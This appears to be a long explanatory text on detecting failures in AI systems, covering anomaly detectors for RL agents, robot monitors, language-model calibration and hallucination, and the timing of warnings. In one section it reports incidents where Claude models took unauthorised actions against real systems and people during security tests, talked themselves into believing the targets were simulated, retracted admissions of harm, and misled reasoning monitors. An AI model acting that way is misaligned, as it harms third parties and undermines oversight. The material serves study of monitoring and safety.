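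The density detector picked up the stuck engine only through its effects on the spacecraft. The log contained the agent's commands but not what the engine did, and the spacecraft soon reached states that were rare in normal runs. An engineer could not tell from such an alarm which part had failed.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise its alarm late. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data, and many faulty steps scored above their normal counterparts without reaching it. The time-series detector was almost as good as PEDM at recognising enlarged movements, with an AUROC of 0.899, and it raised its alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

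### Comparing the same moment in two runs

Testing a detector by comparing its scores before and after a fault begins can be badly misleading, because scores also change over a normal run. A detector that only counted the steps since the start would give every step after the fault a higher score than every step before it, so its AUROC would be a perfect 1.

Mittag and colleagues instead use a *matched-time* comparison. They pair each faulty run with a clean run that has the same random seed, and compare the two runs' scores at step 300. The step counter would then get 0.5, since its scores are the same in both runs.

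One of the eight detectors, like the step counter, mostly distinguished late steps from early ones. It measures *Lyapunov divergence*, the speed at which similar stretches of behaviour move apart, which should change if a fault makes the agent less stable. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in the before-and-after comparison to 0.54 in the matched-time one, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. When the researchers labelled the later part of clean runs as faulty, the Lyapunov detector still reached 0.81.

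The matched-time comparison is useful for testing detectors, but a deployed agent has no parallel run under unchanged conditions to compare against. The closest practical substitute is to use $\mu(t)$ to compare each score with its usual level at the same step of earlier runs. This works best when runs follow a similar timetable. A household robot whose tasks vary in length and order would need some other way to decide which moments are comparable.

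### Fifteen detectors in six environments

OOD-RL-Bench's first results came from one agent in one environment. In a follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors on ten separately trained agents in each of six environments: LunarLander, a swinging two-part arm, three simulated walking or running robots, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They set the strength of each fault by its effect on the data before running any detector, so it could not be chosen to favour one method.

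In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured in steps, with the threshold set instead to flag about 5% of normal steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Prediction error, one network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
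| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |
| Density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 |

Ensemble disagreement did worse than a single network's forecast error, even though it used several networks of the same kind. It measures only how much the forecasts differ from each other and doesn't use the outcomes that the agent observes while running. If the networks all make the same wrong forecast, there is no disagreement to detect, but comparing the forecast with the outcome still reveals the error.

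CUSUM did poorly even on gradual faults, which it seems well suited to detect. Its AUROC for gradually enlarged movements was 0.50 in LunarLander and 0.43 with the swinging arm. These results are weak evidence against CUSUM itself, because this version added up deviations in the agent's state rather than forecast errors. A spacecraft is far above its average height for much of a normal descent, so the total can grow without any fault.

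ACTI, the best detector, used two networks. One predicted the next state from the current one, and the other predicted the current state from the next. The score was the difference between their log-likelihoods. Some normal transitions are hard to predict in both directions, and subtracting was meant to cancel out this shared difficulty.

To test the idea, Mittag and colleagues removed the backward network and changed nothing else. AUROC and the false-positive rate did not change significantly. The forward-only version raised its alarm 2.2 steps earlier and scored slightly better on a measure that depends on the share of alarms that are correct. They therefore recommend the forward-only version, the detector described at the start of this section. They suggest that comparing each score with its normal level at the same step had already removed most of the shared difficulty. Both networks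 were also trained on the same transitions, so their errors may have been too similar for the backward network to add much.

Most of ACTI's advantage came from simpler techniques. For faults of middling strength, averaging over 20 time steps instead of using single steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Calibrating by time step added 0.009. Including the agent's action in the forecast added 0.010 across all fault strengths and triggered the alarm about six steps sooner. In a pilot that used the before-and-after comparison, including the action had seemed to add 0.09.

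The researchers also repeated the test with false fault labels on clean runs. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, appeared to detect these nonexistent faults. Earlier studies that compared scores only within a run may therefore have overstated how well their detectors worked.

The headline figures are still optimistic because they cover only the four faults that the researchers could control in all six environments: noise, missing readings, shifted readings and stuck controls. They exclude the hardest cases in OOD-RL-Bench, which are late readings and faults tied to one action. In LunarLander and Breakout, where the researchers could test late readings, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68.

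The delays also depend on a loose threshold, which flags 5% of normal steps, or about 25 in a normal run of 500. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would go off about 20 steps after a fault began, on average, so a delay of 11 steps is less impressive than it sounds.

Prediction error can also miss sensor noise that changes gradually instead of jumping at every step. If a sensor reads too high by nearly the same amount twice in a row, the change between the two readings is almost correct, and so is the forecast. *DEEDEE* reports that PEDM's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.62 when such noise affected the observations in Cartpole. The paper's own detector reached 0.84 to 0.96 using the average of the readings from the last ten steps and the similarity of the latest reading to the others. These tests labelled all steps before the noise began as normal and all later steps as abnormal,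 so ordinary drift may have affected the exact figures.

### What a guarantee can cover

All these detectors need a threshold, and some researchers have tried to choose one that guarantees a result. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim to guarantee the share of abnormal transitions that their detector will catch. They train five networks to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current state. Reconstruction should be less accurate for transitions that were rare in training. They then measure the errors on further steps in the training environment and set the threshold so that a share $\delta$ of them lies below it. The detector raises an alarm if the errors of all five networks reach the threshold, and they put the guaranteed detection rate at $1-\delta$.

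The paper assumes that the calibration data are plentiful and representative of training. The guarantee also requires that a fault cause errors at least as large as normal ones, which the data cannot confirm because they all come from normal operation. Even if that holds, with $\delta$ at 5%, the threshold is so low that 95% of normal errors also reach it. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces false alarms but can also reduce detections. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate.

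The measured results are more reliable than the guarantee. The detector had an overall AUROC between 0.76 (in Cartpole) and 0.88 (for a simulated four-legged robot), and beat four earlier detectors in all four environments.

An alarm threshold set from normal runs can guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. The method takes the highest score from each of $n$ normal runs, sorts these scores from smallest to largest, and uses the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. If a new normal run is statistically interchangeable with the earlier ones, the chance that it goes above the threshold is at most $\alpha$. With 99 runs and $\alpha$ at 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. This method applies conformal prediction to whole runs, so it doesn't treat neighbouring steps as independent.

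Several monitors for robots vary the threshold over the course of a task. *FailureSpot* (2026) derives it from successful runs held back from training, so that it follows the normal rise and fall of the scores. *Foresight* (2026), which describes another such monitor, cautions that the guaranteed limit on false alarms holds only if the calibration runs match the conditions of use. New lighting in a factory could raise the scores of successful runs, and the limit would no longer apply.

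### Monitoring learned robot policies

Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action* policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes these policies as able to do many tasks but still sensitive to changes in operating conditions. It studies whether training on altered examples makes failure detectors more robust to such changes.

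Some robot monitors follow the same principle as PEDM. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes one for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. The monitor uses a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next, trained only on normal runs. Both the model's prediction error and its uncertainty estimate detected failures better than five earlier methods.

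Using forecast errors to judge the policy requires a further assumption. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) explicitly assumes that the policy should be unreliable wherever the world model makes large errors, because both learned from the same data. That is plausible for unfamiliar states, but small errors don't show that the policy is reliable, since it can choose badly even in a situation whose physics the world model predicts perfectly.

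Other monitors learn from examples of failure. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on camera images from successful and failed runs. Because only the outcome of each run is known, every image from a successful run is labeled with a risk of 0, while the labels for a failed run rise steadily from 0 to 1. A second network uses the current image and the robot's planned movements to predict the first network's features after those movements. The monitor can then estimate the risk of a plan before the robot carries it out. It raises an alarm if the present or predicted risk is too high.

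The table compares ReAP with three earlier monitors on four robot policies in simulation. The first figure in each cell is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Guessing gives 50%. The second figure is how far into a failed run the first alarm came on average, counting a missed failure as 100%.

| Monitor | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
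|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 71.5%, 60% | 87.4%, 41% | 73.3%, 64% | 58.5%, 61% |
| FIPER (novelty and uncertain actions) | 80.8%, 81% | 86.6%, 52% | 81.5%, 49% | 59.7%, 59% |
| SAFE-MLP (the policy's internal features) | 68.7%, 64% | 86.9%, 38% | 66.8%, 61% | 55.9%, 72% |
| ReAP | 77.0%, 33% | 86.5%, 40% | 78.5%, 31% | 77.9%, 59% |

FIPER was more accurate than ReAP with OpenVLA, but it raised its alarm four fifths of the way through the run. With π0, a monitor based on the uncertainty of the policy's actions raised alarms after 16% of the run on average, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, hardly better than random. Liu and colleagues also use a score that combines accuracy with earliness. A monitor that never raises an alarm, or always raises one at the start, gets 0.5. ReAP averaged 0.71 and had the best score with all four policies.

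The planned movements contributed a good deal to this. When the researchers replaced them with movements from another run of the same task, the predicting network's combined score fell from 0.68 to 0.62. On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. SAFE-MLP had a better combined score for folding cloth.

The policies failed in 20% to 52% of simulated runs, far more often than a finished product should. If failures were rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false. ReAP also learned from failures of the same policies it monitored, and a new kind of failure may look different. In the real-robot tests, the alarms did not interrupt the robot, so the results do not show how many failures a warning would have prevented.

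A monitor must also be fast. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a warning has to arrive before the robot's next control decision. ReAP's prediction added 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the π0.5 policy needed. One uncertainty method took 776 milliseconds in total. *Foresight* lists the slowness of large world models as a limitation for agile tasks.

### What surprise cannot reveal

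A forecast of the next state contains no information about what the designers wanted. Mittag and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the rewards in their recorded runs. The scores of all fifteen detectors stayed the same because none of them used the reward. A CUSUM test that did use the reward detected the change better as it grew, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.96.

A monitor that only checks whether the agent's movements match a model's predictions can miss goal misgeneralization. When a CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it moves and jumps just as a model of the game would predict. A monitor that also predicted rewards might detect that none arrived at the end of the level, but by then the agent would have passed the coin, and many deployed agents receive no reward signal.

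In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved the agents' results. However, agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all, which fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no difference to the agent's value estimate.

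A monitor that relies on surprise also cannot detect an error before its consequences appear. A robot that packs a box in the wrong order may place every item exactly as predicted until the last one does not fit. In Go, the rules fix the position after each of the program's own moves, so only the opponent's replies can be unexpected. The cyclic adversary's poor moves would have triggered a surprise monitor from the start, but so would any beginner's, and KataGo beats beginners easily. Nothing unexpected happens on the board when KataGo makes its decisive mistake, and the adversary captures the ring only several moves later. ReAP forecasts somewhat further than the next step, but only to the end of the short sequence of movements the robot has already planned.

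## What language models can tell about their own errors

Anyone can ask a *language model*, a network trained to continue text, whether its answer is right as soon as it has given one, whereas a monitor that relies on surprise has to wait for something to happen. The question matters because language models produce *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods stated as fact. But the model also generates the reply, which may be wrong for the same reasons as the answer.

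### Reading a model's confidence

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $w_1 \dots w_n$ to a question $q$ is the product of these:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid q, w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the probability of one exact wording, which can be low even when every likely wording states the same fact. If a model puts all its probability on a treaty dating from 1648, but splits it equally between "1648", "In 1648" and "It was signed in 1648", each wording has a probability of only one third. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* and found that their probabilities were poorly calibrated.

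In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, called P(True). This estimate does not depend on the answer's wording in the way that the probability of generating the answer does. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, and P(True) gave encouraging results on open questions. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without seeing any particular answer. P(IK) rose appropriately when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint. The predictions partly carried over to unfamiliar kinds of task, but they were poorly calibrated there.

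Another method is to ask the model the same question several times. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model without the necessary knowledge may give incompatible answers. Farquhar and colleagues measured this in 2024 with *semantic entropy*. They grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. If nine of ten answers give the same date, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If all ten dates differ, it is 3.3 bits.

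Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple version on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and declined to give a final answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results for four models that were among the strongest at the start of 2026. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, and the models declined to answer the remaining questions.

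| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Opus 4.5, but it also removed some correct answers. When GPT-5 gave two consistent answers, it was still wrong about a quarter of the time. Repeated answers from one model can share a mistake, just as the members of an ensemble can.

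A stricter check changes the question in a way that should not change the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate chess positions without pawns before and after rotating the board 180 degrees, which does not affect who is winning. At most 10.6% of the pairs received evaluations within three pawns of each other, and the models often called the rotated positions illegal. When the two evaluations in a pair differ widely, at least one must be wrong, even if the correct evaluation is unknown.

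Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, measures calibration this way. Kalai and colleagues note that when all reported scores were still below 30%, most models had calibration errors above 70%, meaning they reported near-certainty while getting most answers wrong.

However, few users ask for a percentage, and most see only the wording of an answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that wording reveals errors. They put 142 factual questions to five openly available models, once in full and once without a necessary detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and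 52.0% of those guesses were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to the full questions.

The models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging detected errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). The models hedged about as often in wrong answers to the incomplete questions as in wrong answers to the complete ones. They may have hedged less because they were instructed to answer concisely and used little or no step-by-step reasoning.

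A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict whether a model's answer is right, using the model's internal activations instead of its words. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that probes could detect many errors, but that a probe trained on one kind of question often failed on another. Sometimes the activations pointed to the right answer while the model kept giving a wrong one, much as Leela's middle layers found chess moves that its final layer rejected.

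### Familiar names and confident inventions

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, describes a mechanism inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that explains some of the answers the model confidently makes up. The mechanism involves *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. When a user asks a question, a group of features that favours declining to answer is active by default. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this group, which lets the model answer.

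When the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, it recognised the name and answered basketball. It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. When they artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

The same thing can happen without interference when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the model's tendency to decline. This is another form of the confusion between novelty and error, because familiarity with a person is a poor guide to whether one knows a particular fact about them.

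The experiment with Batkin is good evidence that these features can cause a model to make something up, but it is less clear how many ordinary hallucinations they explain. The researchers studied only one model, using a simplified copy of its network, and their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Models also differ greatly in how often they treat an invented name as real. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models answered questions about 200 made-up species of microbe. The names had two parts, like real ones, and the instructions allowed the reply "NA" for an unknown species. Across all models, 33.6% of replies assigned a nonexistent species to a category. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for a small Llama model. Models can therefore avoid confidently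 inventing an answer about an unknown name, though declining a made-up species is easier than recognising a gap in their knowledge of a real one.

### Reports about internal states

Another 2025 study from Anthropic, Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can report on what is happening inside its network. Such reports are hard to verify because a model can write a convincing account of its thoughts by imitating how people describe theirs. Lindsey therefore created an internal state whose content he knew by recording the activity associated with a concept and adding it to the network during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

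Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It rarely or never reported detecting a thought when nothing had been injected. It did not detect injections that were too weak, and its output became confused when they were too strong.

In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the word's concept into the model's internal activity before that point, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activity, not only on rereading the text.

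Both tests show that some self-reports are connected to the network's activity, but they give little reason to rely on such reports for detecting errors. The model missed four out of five injections, and an injected concept is an artificial disturbance. A wrong belief learned in training would be part of the model's normal activity, so there would be nothing unusual to detect.

### Why grading can reward guessing

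Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors and persist because of how developers grade their models. A model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, but it cannot work out unseen facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of facts that occur exactly once in a sample is a standard estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives, even if the text contains no errors.

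This prediction applies before developers train the model further to be a reliable assistant. That later training could teach it to decline to answer, but most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than declining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this scoring.

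On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose giving 0 points for declining and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, where $t$ is the confidence that should be required for an answer. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

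$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, so the model should give it. At 60% the expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, and the model should decline. With this penalty, the recorded answers of GPT-5-mini would score −46 points per 100 questions and those of o4-mini −210.

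The questions did not mention a penalty when the two models gave those answers. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when an error would lose few or no points and decline when it would lose many. They tested the four models in the table above this way in 2026. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

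This result also counts against the simplest version of the argument, because the models still guessed too much when the stated rules no longer rewarded guessing. They may have done so because they were developed under the old grading. But a model that overestimates its chance of being right will answer too often whatever the penalty for wrong answers, so better grading helps only if training under it also improves the estimate. The experiment did not train models under either kind of grading, so it could not test this. It did show that the agreement check lowers a model's score under the usual rules and raises it under the proposed ones, so the proposed rules would give developers a reason to adopt the check.

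Grading is one pressure towards confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training on human preferences as another, since raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. The proof does not rule out a model declining more of the questions it would probably get wrong.

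Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model that follows stated penalties well may still misjudge how serious an error would be in ordinary use.

### Forecasting success and correcting mistakes

An agent that works on a task for hours has to judge whether it can complete the whole task, as well as whether each answer is right. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, though most gave higher chances of success to tasks they later completed than to those they failed. On tasks with many steps, several of the strongest models became more overconfident as they worked. The models' decisions about which tasks to accept were roughly rational given their forecasts, so their poor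 decisions came from overconfidence.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Forecasts made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. The finished work gives the agent much more information, but this includes its own arguments for what it did, which may make a wrong solution look convincing. Asking the agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, gave the best calibration.

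A model's ability to correct its mistakes depends heavily on where the evidence of a mistake comes from. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. Models from 2026 do somewhat better, but the gain can be small. In one condition of the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues told the four models to answer every question and had each choose the better of its two attempts. This raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

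In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that fourteen models often left an error uncorrected in their own text but corrected the same error when it came from a user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models could evidently recognise the error but had not been prompted to look for it. These models had not been trained in long reasoning, as many newer models are, and that training may make such checks more common.

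Outside feedback is more dependable than a model's own judgment. Kamoi and colleagues concluded in a 2024 survey that models correct themselves well when they have reliable external feedback. When an agent's program fails a test, for instance, the agent gets evidence that does not come from the reasoning that produced the program, though it still has to interpret that evidence correctly.

### Models that misjudged their situation

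In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined cases in which Claude models ignored or explained away such evidence. During security exercises, the models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first thought that the models believed they were in a simulation, because they often wrote this in their reasoning. After a closer study, it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards conclusions that allowed them to continue the task.

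The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached this conclusion in its reasoning only three times, or for about 1% of the results. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. The comparison is not quite even, because only the copies were asked directly, but it shows that the model could recognise the evidence.

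The researchers also restarted the run from many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model carried out the plan, at around action 1,400. Unlike KataGo's estimate, which reflected the danger too late, these acknowledgements were most frequent near the decision and then became rare.

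The signal also did not reliably change what the model did. At the point of decision, adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet did stop the model from continuing by the same route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% when placed three turns earlier.

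The model's self-reports also depended on how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers when asked an ordinary question and in 27% when told that the operators would not read the answer. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when given additional clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A monitor that checked only whether the model recognised its surroundings as real would have missed this mistake.

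A separate incident occurred in July 2026 during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI then replayed the most serious run in a simulation. The researchers stopped the replay just before a harmful step and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. These additions suggested or stated that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

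With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every observed run. With an explicit instruction not to attack as well, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

These answers are evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge, but the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, the gap was clear in three models instead of six. A question may also make a model consider something it otherwise would not. When models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct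 may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they did not test this.

Another weakness of the replay is that it really was a simulation, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often considered that someone might be testing its behavior.

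A model's mistaken account of its situation can also mislead other systems. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterward and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic investigated in September, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its environment was simulated and no one could be harmed.

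## Whether a warning comes in time, and what a system can do with it

When questioned, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the danger early enough for someone to stop it, but KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often fell only when its ring of stones was already lost.

### The time budget

A warning can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}} < t_{\text{window}}$$

The window runs from the first error to the last moment when the harm can be avoided. The detection delay runs from the same error to the alarm. The reaction time covers everything after the alarm, including any wait for a human and the time to carry out the response.

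If a program edits a document and saves every version, a warning can come at practically any point and still be in time. If it comes the next day, the only loss is the wasted work, unless the program has already sent the document to someone.

In Go, the window is measured in moves because the position doesn't change while a program thinks. Reaction time therefore hardly matters, but detection delay does. AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances didn't drop until eight moves after its mistake against Lee Sedol, and reacting faster at that point could not have recovered those moves.

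A car keeps moving while its computer decides what to do, which leaves less room to stop. At 44 mph it covers about 20 metres a second, and it needs another 21 metres to stop with hard braking on a dry road. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing down when something is unclear gives the car more time to respond. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica when a nine-year-old came out quickly from between two stopped cars. The Waymo braked but still hit the child, who reported minor injuries. Its braking distance at that speed was about 15% of the distance at 44 mph, which probably limited the harm.

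### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed what the software had recorded about the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
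| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

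The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with the same label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

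At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted the operator when it began. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard because its designers allowed that only if it would prevent the collision. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

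The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software registered the emergency. Braking as hard as the car and road allowed, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, not counting the distance travelled before the brakes took hold. Uber had limited automatic braking to less than that, and at Uber's limit the car would have needed at least 27 metres. So even without the one-second pause that followed, the car could barely have stopped in time, and only with full braking. After the pause, only about 3.5 metres remained.

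The car had detected an object more than four seconds before it registered the emergency, so most of the delay came from interpreting what the sensors had picked up. The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty. By 2.7 seconds before impact, the label had changed several times and the car still had more than 50 metres, enough to stop even within Uber's braking limit. A monitor that slowed the car whenever a label kept changing might have prevented the crash. But it might also have slowed the car constantly, since the NTSB does not report how often labels changed for harmless objects.

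Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own automatic braking system. Uber switched it off during self-driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, because slowing the car gave her time to get past. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors.

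Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and gradually removed the one-second pause. It reported no increase in hard braking caused by false emergencies. If that is right, Uber could prevent such braking without the pause.

### When to act, stop or ask

A system that has detected a possible problem in time can act anyway, stop, or ask for help. Suppose that an error costs $C$, help costs $c$, and the system's action has a probability $p$ of being wrong. If the helper is always right, asking is worthwhile when

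$$pC > c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c}{C}$$

If an error carries a loss of $C = 100$ and asking for help a loss of $c = 5$, the system should ask when its probability of error is above $c/C$, or 5%. If the helper is wrong with probability $q$, the threshold rises to $c/C + q$, which is 8% for a 3% error rate. Stopping also carries a loss, and the system should choose whichever of acting, asking and stopping has the lowest expected loss.

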